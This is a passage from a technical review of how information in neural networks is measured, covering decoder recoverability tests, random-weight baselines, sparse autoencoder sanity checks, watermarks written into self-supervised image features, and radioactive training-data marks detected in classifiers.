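The recoverability study by Spiridonov and colleagues, from October 2026, applies these ideas to image networks. A convolutional layer reads its input one small square patch at a time. It multiplies the patch by a weight matrix, normalises the result and applies an activation function, which in many networks sets negative numbers to zero. The study collects patches x and the layer's outputs z, and fits a decoder that reconstructs x from z. Its score on new patches is

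R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of x),

which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average.

The study uses natural inputs with no planted bits, so a decoder can score well even on information the layer discarded. Neighbouring points in a photograph are usually similar, so if a layer passes on one and discards the other, the decoder can still guess the missing one. If a random bit were planted at the discarded point, the decoder could not infer it from the neighbouring one. The study is useful here for how it treats the decoder.

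Spiridonov and colleagues' main decoder is linear, with weights calculated from the exact least-squares formula. This requires no iterative training, so a low score cannot come from poor optimisation. To find out what a linear decoder misses, they also built three larger decoders. Each adds a small network to the linear decoder, with a hidden layer 1, 4 or 16 times as wide as the output of the layer being decoded. The added network's contribution starts at zero, so each larger decoder begins from the linear solution.

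They set two requirements before running the ladder on 60 cases (four layers in each of five networks, with three kinds of weights). The score had to change by less than 0.01 between the two widest decoders in at least 80% of cases. A decoder trained on shuffled targets, with each output paired with the wrong patch, had to score below 0.1 in at least 90% of cases. The decoders failed both requirements, meeting the first condition in 63% of cases and the second in 58%.

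Scores had levelled off in all 21 cases without a bottleneck, where the output has more numbers than the input effectively needs, but in only 44% of the 39 cases with one. The reported recoverability for a bottleneck layer is therefore a lower bound.

The failure with shuffled targets is harder to interpret. A decoder trained on wrong pairings can learn only the average patch, so it should score about zero on new data. The second-widest decoder instead had a mean score of 0.107, and the widest 0.124. If the formula measures variance around one overall mean, guessing the average patch would earn some credit, but that would not explain why the score grows with width. When a shuffled control does not score at chance, the scoring or the data split needs checking before anyone interprets the real scores.

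The difference in score between trained and random weights varied less across decoders than the scores themselves did. Between the linear decoder and the widest one, the difference kept its sign in 18 of 20 layers and changed by a median of 0.010. Spiridonov and colleagues treat effects smaller than about 0.01 as within the decoder's margin of error.

### What random weights control for

Some layers would pass on nearly all the information in their input whatever their weights. In ResNet50, a 50-layer image network, the layers that expand the number of channels have an R² of about 1 at every depth. High recovery from such a layer is not evidence that training made it preserve information. A random-weights baseline measures the architecture's contribution by repeating the test with untrained weights and a newly fitted decoder.

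Averaged over layers, recovery was lower with trained weights than with random ones in 10 of the study's 13 networks. The average difference ranged from −0.103 to +0.039. If a trained network only matches a random baseline, its recovery can't be attributed to training. That result doesn't show that the network has lost information, since random matrices often preserve it well.

The baseline also separates the effect of a layer's weights from the effect of its inputs. In the last layer of VGG16, another image network, recoverability was 0.98 after training on a dataset with 10 classes and 0.75 after training on one with 100. The gap between the two versions, averaged over all layers, was 0.124 with trained weights and 0.123 with random ones. The gap must therefore come from the patches that reach each layer rather than from what the layer does to them. This inference works because Spiridonov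 and colleagues randomised only the layer under test and kept the trained layers before it. Randomising the whole network would also have changed the inputs.

Hewitt and Liang's baseline was also only partly random, because it ran an untrained network on ELMo's trained word embeddings. A linear probe on this baseline tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, almost equal to the 96.6% from ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was much lower, at 20.6 against 31.4. Similar recovery rates can have different causes, and Hewitt and Liang's explanation in this case is that word identity is easier to read from the untrained network, so probes on it can rely more on word identity.

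Random weights differ from trained ones in many ways at once, so Spiridonov and colleagues copied one property at a time from the trained matrix onto a random one. Copying the singular vectors, which determine the directions a layer reads and writes, raised recoverability in 11 of 13 networks. Copying the singular values, which are the gains, lowered it in all 13, as did matching how often each output is active. In ResNet50 the three effects were +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, while the full difference between trained and random weights was only −0.003. A near-zero difference from a random baseline can therefore result from several real changes that cancel out.

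A least-squares decoder can undo any non-zero gain when there is no noise, so the effect of the gains presumably arises in the activation function, where they influence which outputs fall below zero and disappear. The controls show only associations, and no single property accounted for the difference between trained and random weights in every network.

### A test with exact answers

To learn how well R² tracks information, Spiridonov and colleagues built a case small enough to solve exactly. The inputs were 3 × 3 patches of black and white pixels from natural images. Only 512 such patches are possible, and their frequencies were known. Small encoders turned each patch into 2 to 12 numbers. The test needed noise, as the linear model did, so they added Gaussian noise and could then calculate both the information each encoder retained and the best possible reconstruction.

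Across encoders, the rank correlation between R² and retained information was 0.85 for the linear decoder, 0.90 with a small network added and 0.97 for the optimal decoder. These correlations are high, but researchers usually want to know which of two particular encoders retains more information. The table shows how often it was the one with the higher R², for pairs that had the same size, activation function and noise and differed by more than 0.1 bit. Random guessing would be right half the time.

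| Encoder compared with a random one | Linear decoder | With a small network | Optimal decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to reconstruct the patch | 98.6% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Low-rank | 85.4% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| Orthogonal | 75.0% | 83.6% | 91.4% |
| Trained to predict a label | 67.8% | 76.6% | 90.1% |

The bottom row most resembles the study's main comparison, between networks trained to classify images and networks with random weights. In that row, the linear decoder picks the wrong encoder almost a third of the time. With a small network added, it is still wrong nearly a quarter of the time, so agreement between the linear decoder and wider ones is less reassuring than it appears.

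### Why R² favours high-variance directions

Even the optimal decoder's R² sometimes ranks encoders wrongly, because R² weights each direction by its variance, while information depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose a patch has ten independent Gaussian directions, one with variance 91 and nine with variance 1. Encoder A passes on only the strong direction and encoder B only the nine weak ones, with noise at a fifteenth of the signal's variance in each direction. The best decoder then recovers 15/16 of the variance in every direction it receives, so A's R² is 0.91 × 15/16 = 0.85 and B's is 0.09 × 15/16 = 0.08. But each direction passed on carries ½ log₂(1 + 15) = 2 bits, so A transmits 2 bits and B transmits 18.

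Spiridonov and colleagues found such reversals with realistic statistics, using Gaussian inputs whose covariances matched those of patches from four layers of ResNet18. In one layer at low noise, the trained filters carried 206 bits and random filters carried 261. In two other layers, the trained filters also carried less information but had a higher R² at low noise. The two measures disagreed in 6 of 16 comparisons between trained and random filters. They also disagreed in 13 of 15 comparisons between ordinary random filters and random filters with the trained filters' singular values. These counts include several noise levels per layer, so the evidence comes from only four layers.

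A score for reconstructing natural inputs is therefore a poor predictor of whether a planted message will survive. In the ten-direction example, losing any one of the weak directions would lower an encoder's R² by less than 0.01 but erase any message written along that direction. An experimenter can test those directions by planting messages along them at whatever strength is needed.

### Sparse autoencoders and planted features

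The decoders so far learned from examples with known answers. A sparse autoencoder has to find the message without being told what it is. The method rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and using only a few at a time. An activation vector would then be

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m,

where the f's are feature directions and most of the coefficients are zero. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and an encoder that picks a few of them for each vector, so that their weighted sum comes close to x. Researchers hope that the learned directions, called latents, match the features the network uses. On a real network they cannot check this, because nobody knows the true features.

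In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted features by drawing 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and making each vector from about 20 of them. The vectors did not pass through a network before decoding, so the experiment works like a bypass test of the autoencoder. To favor the autoencoder, they gave it exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. In the more realistic of two settings, some features were thousands of times more common than others. In that setting, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

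An autoencoder can explain most of the variance while recovering few of the features, because common features contribute most of the variance. At the frequencies used in this experiment, the most common 9% of features account for about 58% of it. An autoencoder that finds only those features can reach 71% by using combinations of its other latents to approximate some of the remaining variance. Almost all the features that the autoencoders recovered were common ones.

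In the other setting, all features were equally common, so frequency cannot explain the poor recovery. A BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance there but matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. The likely reason is that the directions are crowded. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, and so accounts for about 12% of its squared length. Repeatedly picking the direction that best fits the remainder could reproduce most of the vector in 20 steps without using any true features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns something like this selection, but do not claim to have confirmed it.

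TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in the same setting. The vectors therefore contained enough information to identify the features, and the other three decoders failed entirely because of their own limitations. Without the TopK result, or the list of planted features, a researcher might have concluded that the features were unrecoverable.

### Random baselines and the defence of the method

Korznikov and colleagues then tested real language models, whose true features are unknown, using partly random autoencoders as baselines. One baseline fixed the directions at random values and trained the rest. Another fixed the encoder's weights at random values. A third let each direction move but kept its cosine with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, an open language model. Concept detection is the accuracy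 of a classifier that uses a single latent, with chance at 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
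| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders and that these metrics cannot establish that an autoencoder has found real features. The results support the second conclusion better than the first, because no single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every metric. Across models and layers, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on concept detection and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

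The baseline that does best on editing is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so this baseline can still learn a great deal. Fixing the directions completely is the cleaner test, and it lowered the editing score from 0.720 to 0.554. Concept detection barely fell, so it is weaker evidence of real features than editing is. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will track any given concept by chance.

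One defence of sparse autoencoders is that a group of latents may capture a concept together even if no single latent does. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by giving the classifier five latents. The best baseline's accuracy was still only 2.6 to 7.1 percentage points below that of the trained autoencoders. They add that researchers usually label and manipulate latents one at a time, which the group interpretation would not justify. They describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict against the method.

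*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) had already raised a related challenge by reporting that autoencoders produced similarly interpretable latents whether they were trained on random or trained language models. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, the interpretability researchers Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, among others, accepted the results but attributed them partly to the automated pipeline that scored the latents. The commenter was not very surprised that autoencoders learn features of the data instead of the model's own. On this account, the results do not imply that the latents are meaningless, but a high interpretability score does not show what the model itself has learned.

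An audit of the benchmarks supports the same conclusion. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin found that two metrics in the standard evaluation suite should not be used at all, and that the others are noisier and worse at telling autoencoders apart than researchers had assumed. If a metric can hardly separate good autoencoders from bad ones, a near tie with a random baseline is weak evidence about either. Planted features avoid that problem, and *SynthSAEBench* has them on a larger scale, with correlations and hierarchies among the features. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four autoencoder types on it, TopK again came closest to the true directions, with an average best cosine of up to 0.825. The Matryoshka type, with 20 active latents, explained 77% of the variance and had an average best cosine of 0.309.

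## Messages written into the features of an image network

One way to keep a decoder's own learning out of the result is to use one that never learns from messages. Fernandez, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) did this with an image network in *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces*. They wanted to hide a 30-bit message, or watermark, in a photograph and still be able to read it after someone cropped, blurred or compressed the photograph.

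Fernandez and colleagues used a ResNet-50, which turns an image into a feature vector of 2,048 numbers. It had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with DINO, a self-supervised method that does not use the labels. In DINO, a student network receives altered versions of a picture and learns to match a teacher network's output for other versions of it, while the teacher's weights follow a running average of the student's. This favours features that change little when a picture is cropped, blurred or recoloured, so the researchers expected messages written into these features to survive the same alterations. They kept the network's weights fixed throughout.

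### Whitening and the sign rule

Raw features vary much more in some directions than in others, and their average need not be near zero. If nearly every photograph has a positive value along some carrier direction, then one value of the bit is there already and the other is hard to write. Fernandez and colleagues correct for this by whitening. From the features f of 100,000 images, they estimate the mean μ and the principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the features are uncorrelated. With these directions as the columns of U and their variances on the diagonal of Λ, the whitened vector is

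x = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (f − μ).

Whitening centres the features, rotates them onto the principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation. Components with raw standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 both end up with a standard deviation of 1.

The carriers a₁, …, a_k are random perpendicular unit vectors in the whitened space, and they serve as the secret key. Each bit mᵢ is +1 or −1, and the decoder reads it as

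m̂ᵢ = sign(xᵀaᵢ).

Only the whitening depends on data, and that data contains no messages. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) also reads bits by their sign, and it calls it crucial that the features of unmarked images be isotropic, meaning distributed alike in every direction. Whitening equalises only the variances, so a skewed distribution could still favour one sign. That would affect the false-alarm rate on unmarked images, but it would not raise the recovery of random bits above the 50% expected by chance. *OptMark* (2025) uses whitened carriers and the sign rule to mark images while a generator is producing them.

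### Writing the message by gradient descent

In the linear model, the experimenter added a fixed change at the planting site. Here the planting site is the image's pixels, but the carriers belong to the reading site, so the encoder has to search for a pixel change that has the right effect on the features. It starts from the original image and repeats four steps 100 times:

1. Scale down the pixel change in smooth areas, where people would notice it, and shrink the whole change if it exceeds the distortion limit.
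2. Apply a random rotation, crop, blur or resize to the image, or leave it as it is.
3. Compute the whitened features x and the loss.
4. Follow the gradient of the loss back through the network and adjust the pixels.

The loss is

L = λ · (1/k) Σ max(0, 5 − mᵢ xᵀaᵢ) + mean squared pixel change,

with λ = 50,000. A bit stops contributing once its dot product has the right sign and a size of at least 5, which is five standard deviations of natural variation. If the optimiser reached that margin on all 30 carriers, it would typically move the features by about 28, compared with a typical length of √2048 ≈ 45. That is a large change in the features, but the change in the image is small. The limit was a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 2.55 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

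### Recovery after cropping, blurring and compression

Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 photographs. The "practised" column shows whether the optimisation used to write the message included the alteration.

| Alteration | Practised | Bits correct | Whole messages correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Blur | yes | 99.5% | 95.4% |
| Rotation by 25 degrees | yes | 96.7% | 56.6% |
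| Crop to half the area | yes | 95.2% | 41.7% |
| Crop to a tenth of the area | only to a fifth | 71.1% | 0% |
| Change of hue | no | 97.5% | 68.4% |
| Doubled brightness | no | 91.3% | 39.3% |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | no | 79.2% | 1.1% |
| Phone screenshot | no | 76.1% | 0% |

Errors cluster in certain images. At doubled brightness, 8.7% of bits were wrong. If every bit had failed independently at that rate, 93.5% of messages would have contained an error, but only 60.7% did. Fernandez and colleagues observed that images with little texture were harder to mark, because the encoder suppresses changes in smooth areas. The recovery rate therefore depends partly on the texture of the photographs, which is not a property of the network.

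Image size has a similar effect. In another test, with a limit of 33 dB, cropping images to a tenth caused errors in 18% of bits at the original resolution and in 45% after the images were shrunk to 128 × 128 pixels. The limit applies to the average change per pixel, so a larger image allows a larger total change. Cropping a small image to a tenth also leaves the network fewer pixels to use.

At the smaller size, the method did about as well overall as HiDDeN, a watermarking system whose encoder and decoder are trained together. HiDDeN made almost no errors after the crop but got 23% of bits wrong after JPEG compression, compared with 16% for the fixed network. Trained decoders have improved since then, and Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, show that three recent ones behave much like the linear model. Each decoder output is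 roughly ±ρ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, so a bit is correct with probability Φ(ρ/σ). For the system TrustMark, ρ/σ was 3.11 on unaltered images, 2.67 after JPEG compression and 0.26 after a crop, giving accuracies of 99.9%, 99.6% and 60%.

Gesny and Giboulot also found that the features of these decoders had about as many high-variance directions as the message had coded bits, and little or no variance in the other directions. End-to-end training had shaped the geometry to fit the messages, so high recovery from such a system is weak evidence about how networks represent ordinary images. The DINO network is a better subject because it had learned its features before anyone wrote a message into them.

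### Self-supervised and supervised features

Fernandez and colleagues compared their network with a ResNet-50 trained to classify images, using a simpler task. The encoder pushed the features towards a single carrier a, and a detector declared the image marked if

|xᵀa| > |x| cos θ.

They chose θ so that an unmarked image would pass one time in a million. In 2,048 dimensions, this requires a cosine of about 0.11, or an angle of 84 degrees. Of 1,281,167 unmarked ImageNet images, one passed, which is close to the expected number. The table gives the share of marked images detected at 40 dB.

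| Alteration | Self-supervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Crop to a tenth of the area | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Phone screenshot | 0.76 | 0.18 |

They explain the gap by proposing that a classifier discards whatever it does not need to tell its classes apart. But the networks differ only when the image has been altered. On unaltered images the optimiser could write into both equally well, so the first row provides no evidence of discarded information.

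The blur result mixes two causes, since the self-supervised network saw blurred pictures in training and the supervised one did not. JPEG compression and screenshots are a fairer comparison because they were new to both networks. The large gap on these suggests that the self-supervised network's advantage extends beyond the alterations in its training set. The gap does not show that the absence of labels is the cause, because a network trained on a wider range of alterations may also handle new ones better.

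### What the optimiser conceals

Because the decoder is fixed, a high score cannot result from decoder training. The decoder can still score low when the message is recoverable. If cropping shifted every feature vector in a predictable way, the signs could flip while a trained decoder still recovered the message. The encoder is a larger problem because it adapts to the network.

In the linear model with gains of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, suppose that a bit is readable once the state at the reading site has moved by 1 along uᵢ. The smallest input change that makes the bit readable has length 1/sᵢ, which is 0.5, 1 and 2 for the first three directions. No input change makes it readable along the fourth. An optimiser limited to changes of length 2 can therefore write a readable bit along any of the first three directions. The recovery rate is perfect for all three even though their gains differ by up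 to a factor of four, and the difference appears only in the length of the change needed.

A random carrier conceals more. Take a = (u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄)/2. The cheapest way to increase the dot product with a is to change the input along Wᵀa, and 94% of the squared length of the resulting movement lies along u₁. None of it lies along u₄. The decoder reads the right sign even though the state has hardly moved in three of the carrier's four directions. The largest movement along a unit carrier a, per unit of input change, is

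√(aᵀWWᵀa).

WWᵀ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the pullback metric WᵀW, but WWᵀ describes directions at the reading site. Recovering a message written by an optimising encoder is evidence about which signs the encoder can reach within the budget. There are many ways to reach them in a photograph, because an 800 × 600 colour image has 1.44 million adjustable numbers and a 30-bit message imposes only 30 conditions.

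An optimiser can change an image so that its features in a real network resemble those of a different image. Kinakh, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Security of ML-based Watermarking*, copied watermarks by making small changes to unmarked images until their DINO features resembled those of marked ones. An earlier attack by Sabour and colleagues, described in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), makes one image's hidden-layer activations resemble those of an image from another class.

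A network can decode a hidden message without having learned anything. In *Fixed Neural Network Steganography*, Kishore, Chen and colleagues (2022) adjust an image until a fixed decoder network outputs the message, and in one version the decoder has random weights. The sender and receiver share only its architecture and a random seed. Across its versions, the method hides up to 3 bits per pixel without error. Recovering a message this way is therefore no evidence that the network has learned features. The comparison with watermarking is limited, because Kishore and colleagues looked for architectures that are especially sensitive to small pixel changes, whereas a robust watermark needs a network that ignores most of them.

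### Invariance and natural features

Recovery from altered images is more informative than recovery from unaltered ones because the optimiser does not control the alterations. A bit survives if the alteration moves its dot product by less than its distance from zero. The recovery rates in the table are therefore some evidence that the network's features are stable under blur and changes of hue. The evidence is weaker for blur, because the optimisation could include blurring and so favour pixel changes that survive it.

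Failures to recover a message are harder to interpret. JPEG compression may shift the features of every photograph, which would mean the network is not invariant to compression. Or it may erase, before the image reaches the network, the fine pixel changes that carried the message.

In his doctoral thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, Fernandez (2025) compares three methods of identifying an altered image among a million. The first searched for the nearest stored feature vector. The second did the same after small pixel changes had pushed each image's features towards the centre of the region where they already lay. The third wrote a 20-bit identifier along random carriers and succeeded only if all 20 bits were correct. The table shows the share of images each method identified.

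| Method | JPEG | Blur | Hue | Average over all alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, image unmodified | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Search, features pushed towards their natural region | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Message on random carriers | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

After JPEG compression, the natural features still identified 72% of the images, while the message failed in all of them. Judging by the message alone would therefore have underestimated how stable the natural features are. After a change of hue, it would have overestimated their stability, because the message held up better than the unmodified features. Fernandez attributes the second method's advantage to reinforcing structure that the image already has, whereas a watermark has to impose a signal unrelated to the image's own features.

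The search used a different network, trained for detecting copies, and a different criterion of success, so this is not a clean control. It also shows how much a message's survival depends on the encoder. Blur destroyed 87% of these 20-bit messages, compared with under 5% of the 30-bit messages in the original experiment. Unlike in that experiment, the optimiser took only 10 steps and did not use altered images, although other settings changed too.

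### Proposed controls

Cleaner controls are possible, but neither the original paper nor the thesis includes them, so what follows is a proposal.

One control would allow every carrier a pixel change of the same length, with the adjustment for smooth areas switched off. The experimenter would record how many standard deviations the dot product xᵀa moves and whether its sign is right. For small changes, this takes no optimiser, because the dot product moves by at most |Jᵀa| per unit of pixel change, where J is the Jacobian from pixels to whitened features. This bound is the length of the gradient of xᵀa, which one backward pass computes. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* also compares pixel changes of equal length.

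Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026) show in *Beyond Activation Alignment* that such measurements can reveal real differences between networks. They averaged the pullback metric over many images, within a chosen family of image changes. They then used the differences between groups of networks to derive image changes that separated ordinary ResNet-18s from ones trained to resist adversarial attacks. The separation held on new images and was larger than with random or shuffled controls.

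Another control would replace the random carriers with principal components, writing some messages along those with the highest natural variance and others along those with the lowest. A random carrier in whitened space mixes the two, so recovering a message does not show which the optimiser used. For example, if a carrier gives equal weight to two components with raw standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, moving the dot product by 1 takes a raw change of 14 along the first or 0.14 along the second.

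Studies of adversarial attacks suggest that watermarking may favour principal components with less variance. *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) found that, in the first layer of a ResNet-18, attacked and clean images looked alike along the top ten components and diverged along those with less variance. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) found that the top components of the input contributed very little to adversarial changes, and that the middle ones contributed most individually. Neither result concerns the final features of a self-supervised network, so it remains unknown whether watermarks follow the same pattern.

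The experimenter would also need to pass unmarked images through the same alterations and measure how often their dot products change sign. If, at equal pixel budgets, planted bits survived along carriers where natural values are stable and failed along the others, recovery would be a usable guide to natural features. If low-variance carriers kept their bits while natural values along them flipped, the recovery would be due to the optimiser.

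Low variance alone would not show that a direction is unnatural. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) describes training on images whose only connection to their labels was a small adversarial change, and concludes that such changes can alter features that help classify ordinary images. The experimenter should therefore also check whether a carrier predicts anything about unmarked photographs.

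Both controls would be more informative on several networks. An untrained ResNet-50, with whitening recomputed for its features and the same marking procedure, would be the random-weights baseline. An adversarially trained network would test the opposite case, since its training is meant to stop small pixel changes from having large effects. Fernandez leaves open whether invisible changes could still move such a network's features into the encoder's target region.

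## Directions planted through training data

Fernandez and colleagues passed their watermarks through an already trained network. An experimenter can also plant a message in training data and look for it in a network trained on that data. The message then has to persist through training, and the decoder has to find it in a feature space that did not exist when the experimenter chose the carrier directions.

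In *Radioactive Data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) designed such a test so that the owner of an image collection could show that someone had trained a classifier on it. Each classifier computes a feature vector φ(x) from an image x and has one weight vector wᵢ for each class. In a ResNet-18, φ(x) has 512 numbers. The score for class i is wᵢ·φ(x), and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

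### Marking the images of a class

For each class, the owner draws a random unit vector uᵢ as the carrier. In the simplest version of the method, the owner adds αuᵢ to the features of that class's images, where α is the strength. To do the same with real images, the owner needs an already trained marking network, φ₀, and adjusts the pixels of each image x to get a marked image x̃ that minimises

−(φ₀(x̃) − φ₀(x))·uᵢ + λ₁|x̃ − x| + λ₂|φ₀(x̃) − φ₀(x)|.

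The first term pushes the features along the carrier, and the other two keep the pixels and features close to the originals. The marked images keep their correct labels. Their average peak signal-to-noise ratio was 42 dB, so the marks were slightly fainter than the 40 dB watermarks of Fernandez and colleagues.

A new classifier picks up the carrier because of how the gradient updates its weights. Training on an image of class i adds a multiple of (1 − pᵢ)φ(x) to wᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. If φ(x) contains αuᵢ, each update moves wᵢ slightly further along uᵢ. These updates are larger when pᵢ is low, so wᵢ should align more closely with uᵢ in difficult classes. Sablayrolles and colleagues did find larger cosines between wᵢ and uᵢ in classes with lower accuracy.

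The carriers are random, but each one appears only with its own class, so it helps the classifier predict the label. Marks without a link to the label leave much weaker traces. When the researchers put an ordinary watermark on every training image, they could detect it in the classifier only at p = 10⁻³. Whether a direction survives training therefore depends on its usefulness for the task as well as on the network's ability to represent it.

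### The cosine test

The test statistic for class i is the cosine between uᵢ and wᵢ. If the classifier never learned from marked images, uᵢ is a random direction unrelated to wᵢ. In d dimensions such a cosine has mean 0 and variance 1/d, and for any τ ≥ 0,

P(cosine ≥ τ) = ½ I(1 − τ²; (d − 1)/2, ½),

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function. With 512 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.044, and a cosine of 0.1 has a p-value of 0.012.

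Fisher's method combines the p-values of k classes into

Z = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_k),

which follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom if there is no mark. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so Z then has a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 63. Small alignments add up quickly over so many classes. If every cosine shifted by 0.01, less than a quarter of its standard deviation, the combined p-value would be about 10⁻¹⁰.

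The table gives results for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on ImageNet with random cropping. The third column is calculated from the p-values, assuming that the mark shifts every class's cosine equally.

| Share of images marked | log₁₀ p | Implied average cosine | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.85 | 0.007 | −0.09 |
| 2% | −12.63 | 0.011 | −0.65 |
| 5% | −48.8 | 0.023 | −0.24 |
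| 10% | below −150 | above 0.04 | −0.43 |

With 1% of images marked, such a result would occur by chance about once in 70,000 trials, but the implied alignment is tiny. The p-value measures confidence that some trace of the carriers survived and is a poor measure of how much survived.

Someone without access to the weights can still test for the marks by comparing the classifier's loss on marked and unmarked images. A lower loss on marked images suggests that the classifier was trained on them. This comparison worked only when at least 20% of the training images were marked. At smaller shares, the cosine test shows that the information was in the weights, but the loss comparison could not detect it.

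Sablayrolles and colleagues also added marks directly to fixed features and retrained only the last layer to see how the carrier changes a class vector. Most of each new class vector lay in the plane spanned by its carrier and the vector learned from unmarked data. With half the images marked, the new vector still had a cosine of 0.6 with the one learned from unmarked data. Retraining had added the carrier to the ordinary class direction without replacing it, which helps explain why accuracy barely fell.

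### Why the alignment map is part of the decoder

A network trained from scratch has its own feature extractor, φₜ. Its coordinates need not match those of φ₀, so the cosine between wᵢ and uᵢ has no meaning until something connects the two spaces. Sablayrolles and colleagues fit a matrix M on unmarked images that neither network trained on, minimising the average of

|φₜ(x) − Mφ₀(x)|².

If W is the matrix whose rows are the class vectors, then Wφₜ(x) ≈ WMφ₀(x). The rows of WM are in the old space, where the owner can compare them with the carriers. (The preprint of *Radioactive data* prints the map in the opposite direction, from which this step would not follow.)

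The least-squares solution shows what the decoder measures. Row i of WM is

wᵢᵀM = E[(wᵢ·φₜ) φ₀ᵀ] E[φ₀φ₀ᵀ]⁻¹,

where E is an average over the unmarked images. The new network enters this formula only through its score wᵢ·φₜ. The test is therefore equivalent to regressing each class score on the old network's features and checking whether the coefficients point along the carrier. A positive result shows that the new network's scores respond to whatever the old network represents along uᵢ, but gives no information about the angles or lengths in the new feature space.

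A linear map fitted on unmarked images can also miss the new network's response to the mark. Suppose that unmarked images follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 along uᵢ in the old space, that marked images lie well beyond 3, and that the new network adds max(0, uᵢ·φ₀(x) − 3) to its score. For marked images, the score rises one for one with the mark. For unmarked images, the added term is nearly always zero, so the regression finds a slope of only 0.001.

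Fitting the map on marked images can create false agreement with the carrier. Let s be +1 for images of the class and −1 for an equal number of other images. One old feature equals s plus noise of variance 1, the feature along the carrier is pure noise of variance 1, and a network that never saw a mark produces the score s. On unmarked images, the regression gives the two features weights of 0.5 and 0. If the marking adds 0.5s to the carrier feature, the weights become 0.44 and 0.22, and the cosine between the weight vector and the carrier rises from 0 to 0.45. The network has not changed, so the increase comes entirely from fitting the map to images in which the carrier is correlated with the class.

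Using unmarked images prevents this. If the training data contains no marks, the carriers are then independent of both W and M, so the p-values remain valid even if the map fits badly. A poor map only makes real marks harder to detect. As a check, the researchers ran the test on two networks trained without marks and got p-values of 0.15 and 0.51.

Weak results remain hard to interpret. With 10% of images marked, log₁₀ p was −131 for a ResNet-50 and −138 for a DenseNet-121, but only −33 for a VGG-16. VGG-16 may have learned less of the mark, or a linear map from ResNet-18 features may predict its scores less well. Measuring how much of each network's score the map explains on fresh unmarked images would help distinguish these explanations. The same ambiguity affects the comparison between training from scratch and retraining only the last layer, which needs no map. With 1% of images marked,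 retraining only the last layer gave a log₁₀ p of −38, which implies an average cosine of 0.020, about three times the figure for training from scratch.

Marks can also pass to a second network trained only on the first network's outputs. With 10% of the original images marked, Sablayrolles and colleagues detected the marks in such a copy with a log₁₀ p of −34. *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings* (2022) reports that marks usually survive copying if accuracy does not fall much. This fits the regression argument, because a copy that reproduces the first network's scores also reproduces how those scores respond to the carriers.

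### Marks lost before training begins

A mark may disappear before the new network receives any data. Many image generators learn from images that an autoencoder has compressed or a tokenizer has converted into a sequence of discrete codes. In *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested a watermark that their detector found in every original image. After one pass through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, the detection rate fell to 1%, equal to the false-alarm rate. The same kind of mark, however, passed from one pixel-based generator to another, with detection rates of 82.5% in the first one's images and 82.2% in the second's. The researchers also traced the loss of a mark in an autoregressive generator to its tokenizer.

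An experimenter can use a bypass test to check whether encoding and decoding alone remove the mark. This means encoding and decoding the marked data without the training step, then running the detector on the result. If the mark is already gone, failing to recover it after training is no evidence about what the learner can represent.

### Directions passed on through generated text

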